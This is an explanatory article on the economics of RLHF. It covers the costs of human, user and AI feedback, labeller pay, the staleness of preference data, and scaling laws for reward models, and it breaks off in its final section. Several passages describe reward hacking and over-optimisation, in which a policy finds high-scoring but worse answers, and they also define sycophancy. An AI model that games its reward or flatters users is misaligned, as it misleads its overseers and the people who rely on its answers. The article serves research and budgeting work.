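# The economics of human feedback: how user data, funding and labeller sourcing affect models trained with RLHF

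## What feedback does in training, and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Someone reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model towards the kind of answer people picked. AI laboratories get these judgements from paid workers, from users of their products and, increasingly, from other AI models. The economics of human feedback concerns what each source costs, what a laboratory can learn from it, and how much the spending affects the finished model.

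### From base model to assistant

A language model starts as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Predicting text is different from answering a question. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented assistant model, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms. The process of turning a base model into an assistant is called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it.

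Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only the answers count towards the training, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course, so the model learns to respond to questions but not to ask them. SFT teaches the model to act like an assistant, but each example shows only one acceptable answer, not which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid.

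A comparison is a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths, and the other says that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Nearly anyone can pick the better answer, including many people who could not have written it, which is much of the appeal of comparisons as a unit of feedback.

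No laboratory can keep a person on hand to judge every answer a model writes during training, so it trains a stand-in. A reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score for the answer. The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

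P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. Then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a judge will pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the judge picked. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so the less expected choice changes the scores more. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It assumes that every answer has one true strength, so it does not distinguish between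 people who disagree for good reasons and people who click carelessly.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's *Training Overview* gives the goal as maximising the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from, multiplied by β, a number the engineers choose. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, and a policy with too much freedom finds answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. No person judges answers at this stage, which saves money because the laboratory pays for a judgement once and the reward model applies it to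 as many new answers as the computers can produce.

### InstructGPT

The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. The example answers for SFT covered about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields 6 comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the whole set held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties. These were less informative than the same number of separate judgements would have been, because comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they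 were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on this sort of training was better value than building larger models, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

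That conclusion influenced much of what followed, but it needs some qualification. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison measured the gain from a first round of feedback, which a laboratory can get only once per model. A separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the contractors were not simply rewarding their own taste. The payroll was small, but OpenAI already had a product with users, who wrote 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

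Laboratories have since changed most parts of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert considers it far simpler to run, but says reinforcement learning still wins out where performance matters. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT plus a method such as DPO as the typical combination. AI feedback keeps the same training process but replaces the human judgements with a language model's, at a very different price. Verifiable rewards replace judgement with a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code, as Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* explains. Such checks are objective but narrow, since a correct solution earns the same reward whether it takes 5 lines or 500.

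These methods mostly complement one another. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million example answers, then about a million comparisons, then with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, got most of its reinforcement learning from automatic checks, but DeepSeek still added reward models for general preferences at the end. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that preferences are what remains "when there is no right answer", and much of what people ask an assistant has no right answer.

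### Who judges, and what they can see

Most published work relies on contracted labellers, whom a laboratory pays to judge or write answers, often through a data vendor that recruits them. Labellers see the prompt, the answers and written instructions. They have time to read closely and perhaps to look something up, but they have no access to the person who typed the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to infer what the user wanted from the text alone and to skip prompts that were too unclear, and they concede that the labellers' guesses could differ from what users intended.

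A labeller may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The InstructGPT team generally told labellers to skip questions outside their expertise, which keeps bad judgements out of the data but also leaves the model without feedback on hard questions. Specialists fill that gap. A lawyer, for example, can see that the better-written of two answers misstates the law. Lambert names healthcare and law among the fields where models still need human-made data, and reports in *Preference Data* that buyers have to book labelling work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. However, expertise doesn't show a labeller who asked the question or why.

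The product's own users know what they wanted, and some find out later whether the code ran or the letter got a reply. Very little of this information reaches the laboratory. A user signal is typically a thumb up or down, or a choice between two answers shown side by side, with no reason attached. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT offered him, and the two answers are so similar that it would be hard to tell why he chose one over the other. Users who ask because they don't know the answer have trouble noticing confident errors. People also tend to like answers that agree with them, so the researcher John Schulman has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers.

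An AI judge is a language model instructed to compare or score answers, and it can judge large volumes of text at short notice. Like a human labeller, it sees only the text, so it can't report how an answer worked out in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI feedback as scalable but notes that it may inherit the judging model's biases. The makers of the leading models have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI judges.

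### Why old comparisons lose value

Each comparison is between two particular answers, whoever makes it, and after a few rounds of training the model no longer writes answers like those. Practitioners regard on-policy data as the most useful kind, meaning judgements of answers written by the current model or a closely related one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models under repeated improvement in production, measures the decay. Its engineers collected comparisons in dated batches and tested each reward model on batches newer than its training data. Accuracy was about 55–60% on one type of chat data ("static") and 50–55% on another ("interactive"), where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on a new batch rose once they added it to the training data, reaching 74% (static) and 67% (interactive) for the batch of December 2024. Staleness seems to explain most of the initial drop,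 because pairs that were simply harder to judge would have stayed hard after retraining. Harder pairs could still explain part of it, since better models produce answers that are closer together, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier chat model, shows reward-model accuracy falling as the two answers grow more alike. On the old batches, the updated reward models did as well as before or slightly better.

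Buying more comparisons of the first policy's answers would not have helped. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the theoretical reason. A reward model is an imperfect formula fitted to the first policy's answers, and the best fit for those answers is in general not the best fit for a later policy's answers, even with unlimited data from the first. Public comparisons of other models' answers have the same problem from the start. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns that a reward model built on them cannot be expected to work well on the answers of one's own model, and reports that its team's first attempt confirmed this.

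The remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. In what *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) calls periodic RLHF, researchers gather comparisons for a while, train a new policy, gather more on the new policy's answers, and retrain on all the data so far. This works better than collecting all the data at the outset, and shorter intervals work better than longer ones, but each interval adds a full round of training, which raises the computing bill. Example answers for SFT mostly avoid this problem, because the model imitates them directly and it matters less who wrote them. Comparisons have to be bought repeatedly, and Lambert warns that if a laboratory buys a large batch before its training systems are ready, the data may be out of date by the time it is used.

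### What "better" means

In the InstructGPT result, "better" meant that labellers preferred the answer. Preference is usually measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a reference answer. Preference, accuracy, safety and candour are separate, and feedback can raise one while lowering another. Safety is about whether an answer does harm or could help someone do it. A candid model tells users what they would rather not hear. The opposite fault, sycophancy, is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth.

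InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in some ways but not others. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Their output was less toxic than GPT-3's when they were told to be respectful, about as toxic without that instruction, and much more toxic when they were told to be toxic. Tests of social bias showed no improvement. The models also hedged too much on simple questions, which the team suspected was because labellers had been told to reward humility. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the InstructGPT models generally beat GPT-3. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter model did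 slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though people had preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger.

A reward model combines all of these qualities into one number, along with tone, length and the labeller's passing preferences. *Llama 2* states that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Lambert is warier and calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Accuracy here means agreement with the labeller's choice between the answers shown, all of which may have been wrong.

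## What one judgement costs

Published estimates for one comparison range from about a cent to more than a dollar, and a specialist's hourly rate can push the price past $100. Much of the spread comes from who does the judging, and the rest from what the figures include. Some cover only a labeller's pay, others include the cost of writing the answers, and almost none include the laboratory's own staff.

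### The $1.30 human comparison

To give human and AI feedback equal budgets, Banerjee and colleagues needed a price for one human comparison, which they took from an older project. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 US workers to red-team a model by holding conversations designed to draw out harmful answers. The workers earned at least $60,000 in total and produced 38,961 conversations, or $1.54 each. The public dataset has about 45,000 items, which gives $1.33 each. Banerjee and colleagues quote a range of roughly $1.30 to $1.55 and use the low end, which favours human data.

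Most of the workers came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They could complete at least two sets an hour, so they could earn $15 an hour or more.

A single conversation could produce several comparisons, though, because after every turn the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and a three-turn conversation yielded three comparisons at about 51 cents each. The pay also covered inventing and typing the attack, which a labeller who only compares finished answers doesn't have to do. Both points suggest that $1.30 is too high for a bare comparison at 2022 wages. Banerjee and colleagues checked whether their conclusions held at other prices, but only between $1.00 and $1.60.

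However, the $60,000 leaves out larger costs. Ganguli and colleagues say that full-time engineering, model training and inference (running the finished model) would raise it by at least a factor of ten. That makes at least $600,000, or over $15 per conversation. Some of that money paid for models that Anthropic also used in other research, so a buyer who already has a working model would pay less. Banerjee and colleagues count only the labellers' pay in their $1.30, which they describe as a replication cost, meaning what someone would plausibly pay to commission similar data.

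### The one-cent synthetic pair

For the synthetic data, Banerjee and colleagues used two openly available models. The smaller, with 8 billion parameters, wrote both sides of a conversation and two candidate answers for the last turn. The larger, Qwen-3-32B, judged which answer was better. The team priced the work at the July 2026 public rates of Groq, a company that hosts models for other firms.

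| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing conversations and answers | 273 million, at $0.05 per million | 24 million, at $0.08 per million | $15.56 |
| Judging the pairs | 958 million, at $0.29 per million | 1,313 million, at $0.59 per million | $1,052.67 |
| Total | | | $1,068.23 |

The team ended up with 105,128 helpfulness pairs, so each cost $0.0102. The human price is about 130 times as high. Pairs of summaries cost $0.0194 each because the judge read and wrote more per pair, and the human price is about 67 times that.

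Judging took nearly all of the money because the AI judge assessed each pair 32 times. AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the team shuffled the order between votes and kept the majority verdict. One vote per pair would have cost $32.90 instead of $1,052.67. With the $15.56 for writing, the total would have been $48.46, or about $0.0005 per pair, and the human price would be about 2,800 times as high.

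The other 31 votes changed few labels. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so a single vote would have produced the same label about 92% of the time. At that rate, the team spent about $1,020 to change some 8,600 labels, or 12 cents per changed label. The changes may have been worth the money, but agreement between votes measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Nobody would buy human judgements this way, because 32 votes at $1.30 each would cost $41.60 per pair.

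For each vote, the AI judge read about 283 tokens and wrote about 388. The tokens it wrote cost twice as much as those it read, so they made up about 74% of the judging bill. A laboratory can therefore make AI judgements cheaper by asking for shorter verdicts as well as fewer of them, if the verdicts stay as good.

The one-cent price excludes any trial runs, the training, and the work of designing the prompts and filters. The team also based it on the rate for a similar model, because no company sold access to the exact model that wrote the conversations.

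### Why the ratio keeps changing

AI judging was much more expensive in 2023. In September of that year, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for GPT-4. Comparing two summaries of a Reddit post took about 830 input tokens, for the instructions and text, and about 61 output tokens. Each comparison was run twice, with the order swapped, to offset position bias, so it cost 2 × ($0.0249 + $0.0037), or about 6 cents. Google Cloud's human labelling service charged about 11 cents per 50 words at the time. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human comparison cost about 67 cents, between 11 and 12 times as much. The 67 cents was the price to customers, so unlike the $1.30, it included the vendor's margin.

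At Groq's 2026 rates for Qwen-3-32B, the same two verdicts would cost about $0.0006, roughly a hundredth of the GPT-4 price. Banerjee and colleagues still paid a cent per pair because they bought 32 verdicts instead of two, each more than six times as long.

In the blog article *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) puts the cost at $0.026 per pair when a model with 70 billion parameters writes and judges its own answers. His total of about $280 for 10,906 pairs includes some training. Writing and judging alone came to $144, or $0.013 per pair, which is close to the later figure even though he assumed a larger model and 4,096 tokens for every call. Sarr compares his $0.026 with human prices of $0.30 to $0.67 and concludes that human pairs cost between 11 and 26 times as much.

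The ratio of 130 also mixes dates, since it divides a 2022 wage by a 2026 computing price. Anyone planning a budget needs current figures for both.

### What labellers and specialists earn now

Labelling has moved towards people with more education. In *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, Goldman (2024) quotes the head of an AI start-up as saying that the data his field needed had gone from middle-school level to expert level in a couple of years. Another company, building an AI trainer for dementia carers, told her its labelling costs had risen 40% in a year.

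Most current figures come from job adverts. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, collects rates from Mercor, a US data vendor that recruits professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports on adverts that Bloomberg found. Mercor's advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is for generalists with postgraduate study or a good degree and some experience. The job board AITraining.jobs has two pages that cover many platforms. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives an overall median, and *The AI Training Rate Card* compares what platforms offer for the same kind of work. As an older benchmark, *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports the estimated pay of labellers whom a research team hired through a data partner.

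| Work | Pay per hour | Date and source | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers on a safety project | $7.02–9.09 | 2023, *Safe RLHF* | The data partner's fee |
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | 2026, Dagens PS | Differences between countries |
| Generalists | $50–60 | Undated advert, Mercor | The vendor's fee |
| Median of 3,262 advertised rates | $50 | December 2026, AITraining.jobs | Jobs that state no rate |
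| Lawyers, through Mercor | $60–150 | 2026, Dagens PS | Unpaid time between projects |
| Doctors, through Mercor | $110–250 | 2026, Dagens PS | Unpaid time between projects |
| Condensed-matter physicists | $170 | 2026, PYMNTS | How many people earn it |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | 2026, PYMNTS | The usual rate below the maximum |
| Law, medicine and finance, by platform | $24–300 | December 2026, AITraining.jobs | Differences in the work required |

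Some workers get less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS mentions a company that promised €26 an hour or more for labelling in Swedish, and workers on LinkedIn who reported pay of around €3. Quoting a single price for a specialist would be misleading, because in the last row of the table the best-paying platform offered more than 12 times as much as the worst-paying one.

The cost of a judgement is the labeller's hourly rate divided by the number of judgements made in an hour. At ten comparisons an hour, about the pace at which Anthropic's workers completed conversations, each comparison costs $1.50 if the labeller earns $15 an hour and $5 if the labeller earns $50. The $1.30 figure is still realistic for simple work at the lower end of the market, but far too low for a well-qualified generalist. Specialist answers also take longer to check. If a doctor on $180 an hour needs 20 minutes to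 compare two answers about a drug interaction, the comparison costs $60. If a lawyer on $400 an hour needs half an hour, it costs $200. These times are only illustrative, but they make Sarr's figures believable. He puts an expert comparison at $5 to $50 and a rare specialist's at over $100, without citing a source for either.

Laboratories pay more than the workers receive, because the vendor takes a share. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If the two figures describe the same period, Mercor's customers pay about $1.37 for each dollar that reaches a worker. This is a rough inference from one company's own numbers. Sarr gives a platform markup of 20–30%, again without a source.

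### Cost per usable judgement

A laboratory pays for every judgement that a vendor delivers, including the ones it later discards. The figure to plan with is the cost per usable judgement:

cost per usable judgement = (price + overhead) / share kept

Price and overhead are both measured per judgement delivered. Suppose a laboratory pays $500,000 for 100,000 comparisons, or $5 each. If it discards a third of them, the price per usable comparison is $5 / (2/3), or $7.50. If its own staff and computers add $100,000 in overhead, or $1 per comparison, the total cost per usable comparison rises to $6 / (2/3), or $9.

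The share of comparisons kept matters as much as the price. If better checking raised that share from two thirds to five sixths, the cost per comparison kept would fall from $9 to $7.20. To save as much on price, the laboratory would have to negotiate it down from $5 to $3.80. The laboratory could spend up to $1.50 more on checking for each comparison collected before the saving disappeared.

The number of comparisons is invented, but the contract size is realistic. Lambert gives about $500,000 over six weeks as his example of a smaller contract for preference data. Before the work starts, the laboratory and the vendor have to agree on detailed written instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. They spend the first weeks on calibration, checking what data the instructions produce and revising them. This takes staff time, and Lambert expects the laboratory to discard a larger proportion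 of these early batches, which lowers the share of data kept.

Labellers need answers to judge, and if they talk to the model live, someone has to keep it running. The computing is affordable. Eight graphics processors reserved day and night for six weeks, at Sarr's assumed rate of $2.50 an hour each, cost about $20,000, or 20 cents per comparison in the example. Engineers' time may well cost more, especially if the laboratory swaps in newer versions of the model to keep the data on-policy.

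The laboratory checks the delivered batches itself, which requires people who know what a good judgement looks like. The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Sarr estimates that people would need four to six weeks to produce about 11,000 comparisons, while an AI judge would need hours or days. Meanwhile, the laboratory pays researchers who are waiting for the data, and comparisons lose value as the model whose answers they compare ages, so a smaller share is worth keeping. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model, and he calls this "the cost of doing business".

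The same formula applies to AI judgements. Banerjee and colleagues generated 214,528 helpfulness conversations and discarded about half, mostly because they were repetitive or had unusual lengths. This cost them only about $8, because each conversation cost less than a hundredth of a cent to write and they filtered before judging. Judging the discarded half would have added more than $1,000. A laboratory that buys human comparisons can likewise remove duplicate prompts and broken answers before paying a labeller $50 an hour to judge them.

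### Fixed and marginal costs

A fixed cost stays the same however many judgements a laboratory collects, while a marginal cost is the cost of one more. With human labellers, marginal costs make up most of the total once the contract is large, because instructions cost about the same for 1,000 comparisons as for 100,000, but the laboratory pays labellers for every extra comparison. With an AI judge, each extra judgement costs a cent or less, so most of the money goes to the people who choose the judge, write its instructions and test its verdicts.

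Each additional judgement from a user costs almost nothing. Users aren't paid to click a thumbs-up, and storing the click costs very little. A choice between two answers costs slightly more, because the laboratory has to generate a second answer and many users won't choose. If the second answer costs a tenth of a cent to generate and one user in 50 chooses, each recorded choice costs 5 cents.

The main cost of collecting signals from users is the product itself. A laboratory first has to build something people want to use, attract users, and pay for the computing behind every answer, including the great majority that draw no reaction. Suppose a product costs $20 million a year to run and its users leave 10 million signals in that time. If the whole cost is assigned to feedback, each signal costs $2, more than the $1.30 for a human comparison. If subscriptions already cover the $20 million,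 the signals add almost nothing to the laboratory's spending.

Which of those figures applies depends on the decision. A company that already runs a popular assistant will pay the running costs whether or not it trains on the clicks, so it should consider only whether the signals are worth the cost of sorting them. That cost can still be noticeable when few signals are usable. If each signal costs a tenth of a cent to process and one in 100 is worth keeping, a usable signal costs 10 cents. A laboratory without a product has to count the whole $20 million, minus whatever the product would earn. The product doesn't have to be commercial. The Allen Institute for AI collects thumbs up and down through a research demo, though someone still has to pay to generate the answers.

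## How many judgements to buy

The more comparisons a laboratory already has, the less another one adds. In one recent experiment, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons improved the results about half as much as going from 600 to 30,000. The right number to buy also depends on how often labellers make mistakes, whether they all make the same mistakes, and which quality the laboratory wants to improve.

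### From reward model to policy

Measuring the effect of more data is expensive with human labellers, because researchers have to train many reward models and then pay people to judge the resulting policies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human labellers with a model. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward, used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then check any policy against the "true" reward at almost no cost.

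With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller reward models did little better than guessing. Above that threshold, all the reward models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the true reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it. The threshold may be lower for today's models, which are more capable before they are trained on any comparisons.

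The team then used the reward models to improve a policy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. At first the true reward rose. After a certain point it fell, even though the reward model's own scores kept climbing. This is over-optimisation, a measurable form of reward hacking. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward, R, followed these curves:

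Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the useful part of what the reward model has learned, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. If selection continued until d reached 5, the gain would fall to zero. A better reward model with a β of 0.15 would raise the peak to 1.67, at a d of 3.3.

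More data raised true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking α and β to the number of comparisons. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same form of curve for DPO and similar methods.

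### How quickly returns fall

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose the missing formula for the number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 answers is usually only slightly better than the best of 100, because outstanding answers are rare. In general, the best of N answers is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, so even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of those. The limit on K is similar, because a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations.

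The lower of the two limits determines the result. If K is too small, the laboratory can't fully use the data it paid for, and if K is too large, over-optimisation sets in. Under the theory, K should therefore rise in step with log M, so doubling the data justifies an increase in K of only about 0.7.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line explained 57.1%. On the fitted curve, increasing from 600 to 30,000 comparisons gives two thirds of the improvement from increasing to 300,000. At $5 each, 30,000 comparisons cost $150,000, and the 270,000 needed for the last third of the improvement cost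 another $1.35 million.

A curve based on plain log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and puts the share reached by 30,000 comparisons at 63%. The choice of curve makes little difference for budgeting, because under both, each doubling of the data should add about as much as the last one, or slightly less.

The experiment differed in some ways from a normal purchase of human feedback. Humans did none of the labelling, and the team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new policy. The team also collected 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A laboratory that spread its comparisons over many more prompts might see a different curve.

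### Random error

Labellers misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button. If these mistakes are random, they partly cancel out, and a laboratory can make up for them by buying more labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, work out how many more. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, their bound on the trained policy's error is proportional to

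1/(1 − 2e) × √(1/n),

where n is the number of comparisons. To keep the error at the same level, n has to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². The term 1 − 2e is the gap between the share of right labels and the share of wrong ones. With 10% errors the gap is 90 minus 10, or 80 points, and with 30% errors it is only 40.

| Share of labels wrong | How often two labellers agree | Labels needed, compared with perfect labelling |
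|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 62.5% | 4 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times |

A label from someone who is wrong 10% of the time is therefore worth four from someone who is wrong 30% of the time. If the less accurate labeller charges $1.30 per comparison, the laboratory could pay the more accurate one up to $5.20. The last row also suggests why user signals, which can be very noisy, are useful only with a lot of traffic.

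A laboratory can't observe the error rate directly, but it can give some pairs to two labellers and count how often they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are independent, then

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

If they agree on 63% of pairs, the equation gives an e of about 24.5%, so roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. The laboratory would need about 3.8 times as many labels as it would with perfect labellers.

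Buying several votes on each pair is a less efficient remedy. If three labellers are each wrong 25% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong about 16% of the time. By the same formula, that verdict is worth about 1.9 single labels but costs as much as three. When new pairs are cheap to generate, it is better to spend the money on labelling more pairs once each, and to label a small sample twice to measure agreement.

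The formula for n rests on strong assumptions. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label is equally likely to be flipped, that engineers know the error rate, and that they correct for it with a modified form of DPO. In practice, engineers have to estimate the rate by trying several values. *ROPO* (2024) reports that under ordinary DPO, random flips pull the learned preferences towards 50%. If people truly prefer an answer 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, the model learns a preference of 74%. The model still favours that answer, but too weakly, and collecting more labels with the same error rate doesn't fix this.

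Real labellers also tend to make more mistakes on pairs that are hard to separate, where mistakes do less damage. Aouad and colleagues simulated this by making labels more likely to flip when the two scores were close. This flipped 33.6% of the labels, but the gain still followed roughly the same type of curve.

### Shared bias

If all the labellers prefer the more confident of two answers, even when it is wrong, more labels from the same group will teach the reward model this preference more reliably. Checking agreement won't reveal the bias, because labellers who share it agree with one another. The rule of four noisy labels for one clean one also fails, because extra labels don't cancel a shared bias. One AI judge's mistakes are likely to be similar from pair to pair, so the rule can overstate the value of its labels, even at a cent per pair.

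Shared bias is also a likely cause of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores one point higher is on average half a point better. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score, but never falls. In their experiments it did fall, so either the noise must have been of a more extreme kind or the reward model must have made systematic errors that the policy could exploit.

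Length bias in preference data is well documented. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the better one. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, and the reward models exaggerated this tendency. Early in training, a model picked the voters' preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, the second figure rose steadily while the first stayed about the same.

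More data therefore corrected some of the exaggeration, but it could not be expected to remove the voters' own preference for length, which was part of the data. To correct a bias that labellers share, a laboratory needs different instructions, different labellers or an independent check of the facts.

### Which qualities keep improving

*WorldPM* also measured how different abilities changed as the data grew. Reward models of every size, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, kept getting better at spotting answers with planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point. On questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest failed to generalise on any of them. A laboratory with a small reward model may therefore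 gain little from buying more comparisons on hard subjects.

The reward models' agreement with people's general preferences soon stopped improving, and sometimes declined. This may be partly because the models came to rely less on length and formatting, while some of the test judges still liked both. When the team used its largest reward model to choose answers, the results on one AI-judged test, Alpaca Eval, were best after 600,000 training pairs. On another, Arena Hard, they kept improving until 10 million. Only Arena Hard's instructions ask for concise answers. A laboratory that relied on Alpaca Eval would have stopped collecting data far earlier than one that used Arena Hard.

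Free data can replace some of the comparisons a laboratory would otherwise buy. After training on the forum votes, a 7-billion-parameter reward model needed about 7,000 further human comparisons to score 86.6% on OffsetBias, a test of whether it can reject polished but faulty answers. The same model without the forum votes scored 83.4% after training on about 800,000 comparisons. On a mathematics test, however, the model trained on 800,000 comparisons scored higher, at 79.0% against 71.6%.

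In other recent work, the useful amount of data varies widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated using human checking and AI judges. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this collection beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average across seven benchmarks. *CDRRM* (2026) describes an AI judge that works from a rubric, or list of criteria, written for the case at hand. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed about level up to 20,000. It probably needs less data because it is given the criteria, whereas an ordinary reward model has to infer them from the choices.

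Returns may diminish more slowly for data on individual tastes. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that models of individual users' preferences improved consistently with more data. Laboratories can also learn more from each pair by recording how clear the choice was. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model that used agreement between labellers as a sign of how strong a preference was matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement takes more than one judgement per pair, so the saving in judgements may be smaller or disappear.

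### Example answers or comparisons?

A laboratory must also decide how much of its budget to spend on example answers for SFT. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. The runs used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and mainly used DPO for the comparisons.

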